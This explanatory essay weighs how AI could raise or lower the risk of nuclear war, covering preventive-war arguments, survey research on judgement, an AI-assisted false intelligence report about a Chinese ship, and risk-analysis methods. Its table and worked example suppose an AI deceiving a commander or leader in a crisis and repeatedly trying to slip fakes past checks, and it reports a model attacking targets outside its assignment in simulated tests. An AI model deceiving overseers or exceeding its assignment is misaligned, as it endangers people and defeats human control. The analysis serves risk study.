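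History gives some reason to doubt that states would go this far. No state has launched a preventive war against a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, even when the balance between them was shifting quickly. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

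A leader would also have trouble knowing when to attack. Uncertainty about AI capabilities, which Rendall and colleagues treat as a cause of war, could equally make a government hesitate, since it might be risking its existence to stop a project that would have failed anyway. Even a successful strike on a data center might leave the researchers alive and copies of the model elsewhere. Some analysts Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any lead temporary, which would give the trailing state a much safer option than war. Rendall and colleagues themselves write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

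They reply to Fearon's doubts by arguing that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. This is a good reply when a crisis already exists, but it does much less to explain why a government would start a war in peacetime, when it could wait and gather more information.

### More information and poorer judgement

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by giving leaders more information, at a faster pace, than they could properly consider. It would not have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm. Some of the information might be false, but they argue that even accurate information can lead to a terrible decision because people are bad at weighing very large harms.

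They emphasize two weaknesses. The first is "psychic numbing," in which feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people who suffer. A leader can understand that a million deaths is far more than a hundred thousand without being much more disturbed by it. The second is limited attention. An immediate goal such as saving troops can distract a leader from larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as famine after a nuclear war.

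Their main evidence comes from *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), which reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. One scenario described a ground war against Iran that the United States could win. Participants could instead choose to destroy a major city with a nuclear weapon, which would end the war sooner with no more American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 percent among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent among those told it would kill 2 million.

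Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent, most of it for the smaller one. Killing 100,000 people apparently seemed more acceptable when compared with killing 2 million.

The first result is consistent with psychic numbing, but a simpler possible explanation is that most people reject any nuclear attack on a city, while a minority accepts whatever ends the war. The second result matters more for AI because it suggests that a list of options can change a decision even when nothing on it is false. Software that generates many options could make a limited nuclear strike look moderate by listing it beside a much larger one.

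None of this shows how AI would affect a leader's judgement. In the scenario, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the respondents were ordinary citizens whose choices had no consequences. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues in response that presidents and generals have the same human brains, and that expertise doesn't make anyone immune. That is probably true of the underlying tendency, but a president also has advisers who can object, and he would know that his options might kill his own people.

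Some governments are better than others at raising such objections. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* suggests that authoritarian leaders are freer to act on biases such as overconfidence. If so, the same AI-generated material might do more damage in a government where officials are afraid to contradict the leader.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

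The best real example comes from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The American military readied aircraft and a boarding party to intercept the ship.

Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation. According to the Slovenian outlet 24ur's account of the CNN investigation, they found that an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public and classified information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which military officials are used to trusting. In The Jerusalem Post's account, *US nearly launches military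 operation over AI-generated information*, one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war."

This account relies on unnamed sources, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding a ship would still have been far short of a nuclear exchange, and China would have had many ways to respond. But the case is strong evidence for the early part of Slovic and Lin's argument. Nobody was trying to deceive the military, the error passed through an ordinary staff process, and the finished report gave readers little reason to suspect it. People caught the mistake because they still had time to ask where the claim came from.

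### How AI changes the time available

AI would affect decision time mainly before a nuclear launch, during a crisis or a conventional war, because it won't shorten a missile's flight. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a Washington hearing about this problem. If one side can find and strike targets within minutes, the other may have to decide just as quickly whether the loss of a radar station is part of a conventional campaign or the beginning of a nuclear attack.

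Extra time can change a leader's decision. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers leaned toward an air strike. Kennedy had six days to discuss the options before he announced a blockade. If AI-assisted operations had forced him to decide on the first day, he might have chosen the air strike.

AI could also give leaders more time. On Blair's timetable, warning teams take about three minutes to assess the first satellite data. Software that did this reliably in one minute could add two minutes to the president's seven, if officers gave him the extra time. But it couldn't make radar confirmation arrive sooner.

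### Ways AI could make war less likely

The most obvious benefit of AI is better warning. Agahi expects it to improve how warning systems process, check and present information. Geist and Lohn suggest that more reliable systems could reduce the danger of false alarms like the Soviet one of 1983. Software trained on many examples of sunlight reflecting off clouds might have recognized that error, but it might also have failed if its training data lacked that particular combination of sun, cloud and satellite.

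AI could help verify arms control agreements by examining far more satellite images than human inspectors can. One group at the RAND workshops even imagined an AI that would monitor compliance and rule on violations by itself. But software that counts mobile launchers for a treaty can also help target them. Geist and Lohn's analysis points to a partial solution in which states could watch each other's launchers but could not base weapons within a short flight of them. Inspectors could check the location of such weapons much more easily than the purpose of a piece of software.

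Better intelligence could also reassure governments. A state that could reliably see that its rival was not preparing to attack would have less reason to fire early, and a state that could not hide its own preparations would have less to gain from a surprise attack. Geist and Lohn caution that such reassurance would require both sides to have similar capabilities and peaceful intentions. A state that became confident it could predict its rival's reactions might also take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

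AI might also improve communication in a crisis. In 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Machine translation could now reduce delays in exchanging long or technical messages, although mistranslating a threat would be worse than delivering it late. Geist and Lohn also discuss a more radical idea, in which a state shares the software that advises it on escalation with its adversary. The adversary would then better understand what might provoke a nuclear response, but it could also use that knowledge to act just short of that point or look for ways to fool the software.

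### The net effect

The evidence doesn't settle whether AI raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war overall. Most of the claimed benefits and harms are predictions, and nobody has measured them on a common scale. The known cases are also a poor sample, because an AI error that nearly causes a clash is more likely to make the news than an AI tool that prevents an analyst's mistake.

AI's effect on the risk of war is likely to differ between countries. The United States has submarines that are very hard to find, so it can gain from better warning without much fear for its second-strike force. A state with a few dozen launchers and poor sensors has more to fear from an enemy's AI and may have less capable AI of its own.

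Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Rivals can start to fear a tracking system as soon as they hear about it, but officers need years of testing to learn when they can rely on a new warning tool. The harms could therefore come before the benefits, even if AI eventually made nuclear war less likely.

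## How risk analysts test these scenarios

Risk analysts compare dangers that have little or no track record, such as AI's possible effects on nuclear war, by dividing a disaster into the steps that would lead to it, estimating how likely each step is, and combining the estimates. Engineers use the same method for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. For nuclear war, the totals are very uncertain, so the method is more useful for finding out which step an argument depends on and how wrong someone would have to be about that step to change the conclusion.

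### Defining the outcome and the routes to it

An analyst first has to decide what counts as nuclear war. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) counts any nuclear explosion outside a test, even an accidental one, because any use could draw in the major powers. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts only an attack by one state on another. If an AI fired a nuclear missile that no government had authorized, the explosion would meet the first definition, but it would meet the second only if a war between states followed.

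The estimate also needs a time period. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who wrote a chapter of Scouras's book, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it means nothing without a time period. A constant risk of 1 percent a year, for example, amounts to about 10 percent over a decade and 63 percent over a century.

Next, the analyst lists the ways a war could start. The National Academies' 2023 report describes seven classes of them. The AI examples in the table do not come from that report.

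| Class | How the war starts | An AI pathway that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | A state attacks a non-nuclear or newly nuclear state to remove a future threat | An attack on a weaker rival's AI project |
| Preemptive | A state strikes first because it expects an attack or sees a large advantage | Fear that an enemy's AI has found hidden missiles |
| Escalatory | One side in a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons | AI-guided weapons bring one side close to defeat |
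| Catalytic | Non-nuclear weapons threaten the survival of a state or its ally | An AI-assisted invasion of an ally |
| Accidental | A mishap leads to war | A fault in an automatic launch system |
| Unauthorized | A subordinate uses weapons without the leaders' direction | An AI deceives a commander who has the means to fire |
| Misinformed | Leaders act on false information or faulty analysis | Forged messages, false warnings or bad AI advice |

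The committee uses "catalytic" in an unusual way. Most writers on AI use the word for a war that a third party provokes, which would usually fall under "misinformed" in the committee's scheme. An AI launching weapons on its own initiative doesn't fit any class well, since the launch would be neither a mishap nor the act of a human subordinate. The committee offers its classes as examples and warns that they can overlap, so the poor fit isn't evidence that such a launch is impossible.

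The analyst then turns a class into a specific pathway. A scenario with too few details may hide the steps that matter, but each added detail makes the scenario less likely.

Analysts need to estimate each pathway's consequences as well as its likelihood. Many risk studies multiply the two, but Scouras thinks this is wrong for nuclear war. A small chance of a war between great powers and a larger chance of a single terrorist bomb could have the same product, yet they call for different policies. Estimates of the consequences are also incomplete. According to the National Academies' 2024 report, the Pentagon's models mostly cover blast and other immediate effects, and leave out economic, political and climatic ones.

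### What the American government assesses

For these reports, a committee gathered information in classified meetings over seven months and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception was a tool at Strategic Command for judging how likely deterrence is to fail against each nuclear-armed adversary. Analysts update the assessments daily, and the commander summarizes them each week for the secretary of defense. The president received briefings on them at least twice early in the Ukraine crisis.

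The Pentagon's requirements for the tool excluded AI, cyber and space technology, minor conflicts, and inadvertent or accidental launches, so it left out most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Intelligence agencies don't fill the gap, because inadvertent wars arise from interactions between an adversary's actions and American plans, which the agencies generally don't analyze. The Pentagon may have broadened the tool since 2024.

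The committee's 2023 National Academies report concludes that a single figure for the overall risk may have "little or no policy relevance" because the uncertainties are so large. The committee sees more value in comparisons, such as whether one safeguard would reduce a particular risk more than another.

### Estimates of the overall risk

Some researchers have estimated the overall risk anyway. The simplest evidence is the historical record. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, so by 2021 he could count 66 years without a nuclear war. The table shows how likely such a run would have been if the yearly risk had been constant.

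| Yearly risk | Chance of 66 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

A risk of 10 percent a year is very hard to reconcile with the record, but the record provides little evidence for choosing between 0.1 percent and 1 percent.

Hellman looks for more evidence in near misses. He compares nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tire burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Before that, Concorde tires had already failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Someone who studied those incidents might have grounded the fleet even though it had never had a fatal accident.

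Hellman estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. He thinks 10 percent is too high because the world has survived for so long, and 0.1 percent is too low because, at that rate, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. In that time, the world would have to get through about fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and Hellman expects at least one would end in nuclear war.

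This estimate depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reports that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put it at no more than one in a hundred. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8 percent from crises of this kind. Bundy's estimate implies at most 0.015 percent, far below Hellman's lower bound. Other routes to war would add to both figures.

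Individual incidents are just as hard to judge. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman considers a 25 percent chance of launch reasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. But Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which the submarine never came close to launching the torpedo.

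Baum and colleagues built a broader model but did not put numbers into it. Its 14 scenarios fall into two main branches, one in which a state knowingly strikes first and one in which it strikes first because it wrongly believes it is retaliating. They also compiled 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, the only actual nuclear war. Turning these into probabilities would require judging how close each came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about whether any since 1945 came close at all. Baum and colleagues thought any estimate at this stage would involve considerable guesswork and probably be quite wrong.

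In *What Are the Odds*, Lundgren (2013) considered three pathways to nuclear war: a crisis that leads directly to it, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. Using Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, he found that the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years was greater than 50 percent. This is close to Hellman's estimate, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on much the same Cold War history.

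Experts disagree even more when asked directly. In 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely a nuclear attack was anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. No such attack happened, but that disproved only the answers of 100 percent. Scouras criticizes the survey for not recording the experts' assumptions or reasoning, so nobody can tell whether they disagreed about the risk or understood the question differently.

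The Forecasting Research Institute published a more careful survey in 2024. It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters," people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answers were 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters built their record mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, so it may be weak evidence that they can predict rare events decades away.

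The table converts these estimates to yearly risks by assuming that the risk is constant.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% a year, with bounds of 0.1% and 10% | About 1% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the previous 66 years | Over 50% | Over 1% |
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack within ten years, including terrorism | Median of 20–29% | 2–3% |
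| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | Median of 5% | About 0.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | Median of 1% | About 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. A single terrorist bomb would count in the Lugar survey but probably not in the later one. None of the estimates gives a separate figure for the risk that AI adds.

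The Doomsday Clock can't replace these estimates. Scouras points out that the *Bulletin* has never defined the clock's scale, so nobody can say whether ten minutes to midnight means half the danger of five. The clock also can't reflect short periods of high risk. The Cuban missile crisis came while the clock showed the danger declining.

### A worked example

Even without a reliable total, an analyst can compare two ways AI might contribute to nuclear war. In one, an AI deceives a leader during a crisis. In the other, AI slightly worsens dangers that already exist. The numbers in this example are invented.

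| Step in the deception pathway | Probability |
|---|---|
| A severe crisis occurs in a given year | 0.05 |
| An AI attempts the deception during the crisis | 0.1 |
| The deception survives the checks | 0.02 |
| The leader then launches | 0.1 |
| All four happen | 0.00001 |

The deception pathway leads to nuclear war about once in 100,000 years. If the baseline risk is 0.005 a year and AI raises it by 10 percent, perhaps by making leaders fear for their second-strike forces, the added risk is 0.0005 a year, fifty times the risk from the deception pathway. On these numbers, a government should worry far more about AI's indirect effects than about an AI that tries to start a war.

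But if an AI attempts the deception in every severe crisis and gets past the checks half the time, the second and third factors become 1 and 0.5, and the product rises to 0.0025 a year. The deception pathway is then five times as dangerous as the indirect effects, even though crises are no more common and leaders are no more ready to launch. Two people who agree about nuclear politics could therefore rank the dangers in opposite order because they disagree about what AI can do.

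The third factor might be much higher because software can try many times. If each fake has a 2 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, 35 attempts give about an even chance that at least one succeeds. The chance would be lower if the first few fakes put officials on guard.

### Combining the steps

Each number in the chain has to be a conditional probability, which is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The 0.02 in the example should be the chance that a deception survives the checks during a severe crisis, but an analyst might take it from exercises held in calm conditions. If officials in a real crisis missed one deception in five, the correct figure would be 0.2, and the total would be ten times higher.

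Shared causes can produce a similar mistake, as when warning sensors depend on the same software. If two teams check a report but both rely on the same AI-written summary, the second team adds almost no protection.

An analyst also has to add up the probabilities of alternative pathways. A forged video, corrupted radar data and a chatbot's mistake could each lead to war, and a government that dismissed them one at a time could overlook their combined risk. If the probabilities are small, their sum is a good approximation of the total, as long as the analyst doesn't count the same war twice. In the first version of the example, fifty separate deception pathways, each as likely as the one in the table, would add up to the same risk as the indirect effects.

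### Five tests for a scenario

Most people who hear a scenario won't calculate anything, but the same method suggests five quick tests.

- The scenario should name the AI's access, meaning the person, data or machine through which it would affect a launch. "The AI takes control" skips the step that most needs evidence.
- Each step should have a precedent or a close parallel, since an analyst otherwise has little to estimate from.
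- The scenario should describe the checks that would normally stop it and explain why they fail.
- If the scenario depends on someone or something wanting a war, it should supply a motive. A false alarm doesn't need one.
- Some possible observation should count against the scenario. If its supporters would treat every observation as confirmation, their evidence can't distinguish a world where the scenario is likely from one where it isn't.

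Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is a good film to try these tests on because its plot combines two different ideas. In the first, a deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union, using a plan meant for retaliation if an attack had killed American leaders. In the second, the Soviet Union has secretly built a doomsday machine that will automatically make the Earth uninhabitable if the country is attacked, and nobody can switch it off.

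The policy scenario comes from the National Academies' 2023 report. During a war over Taiwan, Chinese missiles with conventional warheads threaten American ships, and the United States tries to destroy them. But some of China's missiles and command systems have both conventional and nuclear roles, so its leaders might think the United States is trying to disarm them, and they might respond with nuclear weapons. The scenario would involve AI if American commanders found the missiles with an AI tool that couldn't tell nuclear launchers from conventional ones.

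| Test | *Dr. Strangelove* | Taiwan, with AI targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A war plan lets the general order an attack; the machine controls its own bombs | The tool suggests targets to American commanders; Chinese leaders control the nuclear response |
| Precedent | The United States has sometimes authorized commanders to fire if they lost contact; no state is known to have built an unstoppable machine | Dual-use missiles and AI targeting tools exist; no nuclear power has fought this kind of campaign against another |
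| Checks | A recall code and a call between the leaders nearly stop the attack, but one bomber's radio is damaged | American officers can reject a target; Chinese leaders can wait for more information |
| Motive | The general is delusional; the machine needs no motive | Each side wants to win the conventional war or protect its forces |
| Evidence against | Locks that prevent a commander from arming weapons alone | Trials in which the tool reliably tells the launchers apart |

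The film's story about the general was fairly plausible for its time, though coded locks have since made it much less plausible in the United States. The doomsday machine fails the tests. A secret machine can't deter anyone, as a character in the film points out. The closest real system, Perimeter, had to be switched on and left the final decision to a person.

The Taiwan scenario is more plausible because it requires neither an unusual aim nor a new kind of machine. The nuclear response is its weakest step. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones to damage nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This counts somewhat against the scenario, but Russia still had thousands of warheads and no reason to think Ukraine could disarm it. China might have more reason to fear that an American campaign would leave it unable to retaliate.

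### How detail misleads in both directions

Adding details to a scenario can never make it more probable, but often makes it seem so. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. The forecasters probably found the break in relations easier to imagine when the invasion gave a reason for it.

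It is easy to make the same mistake with AI scenarios. "AI contributes to a nuclear war" covers far more possible futures than "an AI forges a video of a Chinese general during a naval exercise, and the president acts on it," but the second is easier to picture. A reader can correct for this by removing one detail at a time and asking whether the war would still happen. If it wouldn't, that detail is a step that needs its own probability.

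Dividing a scenario into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each have a combined chance of about 11 percent, and a skeptic can nearly always add another step that lowers the figure further. That figure is too low if some steps almost always happen together, or if an AI that failed at one step could take another route.

### Low estimates from faulty arguments

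A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The overall risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by the chance that it is right, and the second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of that. A report usually gives only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster X if the argument A is right.

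Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if so, the overall risk is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues don't think 1 in 1,000 is a pessimistic error rate. They cite an analysis of biomedical papers which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

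The mistake could be in the theory, the model or the calculation. The calculation in the deception example is simple, but the model could leave out an important pathway, and the theory that leaders will behave as they did in earlier crises could be wrong.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the original estimate of 0.00001 for deception misses something important and the true risk is 0.001 a year. The overall risk becomes about 0.00006, six times the first estimate but still only about an eighth of the 0.0005 from indirect effects. Deception would outrank the indirect effects only if the risk in the case of a mistake were more than about 1 percent a year, twice the whole baseline. The possibility of error is therefore a good reason to distrust very small numbers, but ranking deception above the indirect effects requires a further reason to think the missing risk is that large.

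The estimate of the indirect effects could also be wrong in either direction. AI might raise the baseline risk by 30 percent, or lower it. The correction that Ord and colleagues propose usually raises an extremely low estimate, because almost any alternative would be higher. Its effect on an estimate that AI raises the baseline by 10 percent is less predictable.

A second argument for a low estimate can reduce the chance of error only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two studies that assume launch codes are secure would both be unreliable if the codes weren't. RAND's doubts about extinction are less vulnerable to this problem because they depend mainly on the physical limits of the weapons.

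### When the past is a poor guide

Critics of low estimates argue that the lack of a precedent is weak evidence when capabilities are changing quickly. No AI is known to have come close to starting a nuclear war on purpose, but AI agents that can break into well-defended networks are very new. Even if they created a 20 percent risk of nuclear war every year, there would be a 64 percent chance of no nuclear war in the first two years. Hellman's 66 years also provide little evidence about this risk, because few of them involved capable AI. His model assumes a constant risk, which would be a mistake if AI made it much easier to deceive officials or corrupt warning data.

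Security can also fail in ways that experts don't foresee, even against weak opponents. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing at Y-12, a nuclear site in Tennessee. They reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs and hammered on it before a single guard confronted them. According to the National Academies, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one to save money, and this increased false alarms about tenfold. The protesters never got inside, and stealing uranium is very different from launching a missile. But an analyst who counted the fences would have badly overestimated how well they worked. The National Academies committee thinks it "possible and perhaps even likely" that a future nuclear conflict will have causes that current analyses overlook.

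The critics are right about the steps that depend on AI. In the British tests of simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more than four times as often as an earlier OpenAI model. A year-old estimate of what an AI agent might do on a network could therefore be far too low. The critics' argument is weaker for steps that depend mainly on people, such as whether a leader who believes a false report will use nuclear weapons. Decades of crises provide some evidence about how leaders behave, and their behavior probably changes more slowly than software.

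In the worked example, this difference limits the risk that better forgery and hacking could add. Even if an AI attempted the deception in every severe crisis and always got past the checks, the added probability of nuclear war would be 0.05 times 0.1, or 0.005 a year. That equals the baseline risk, so AI would double the chance of nuclear war. To add more than that, it would have to make severe crises more frequent or leaders more likely to launch.
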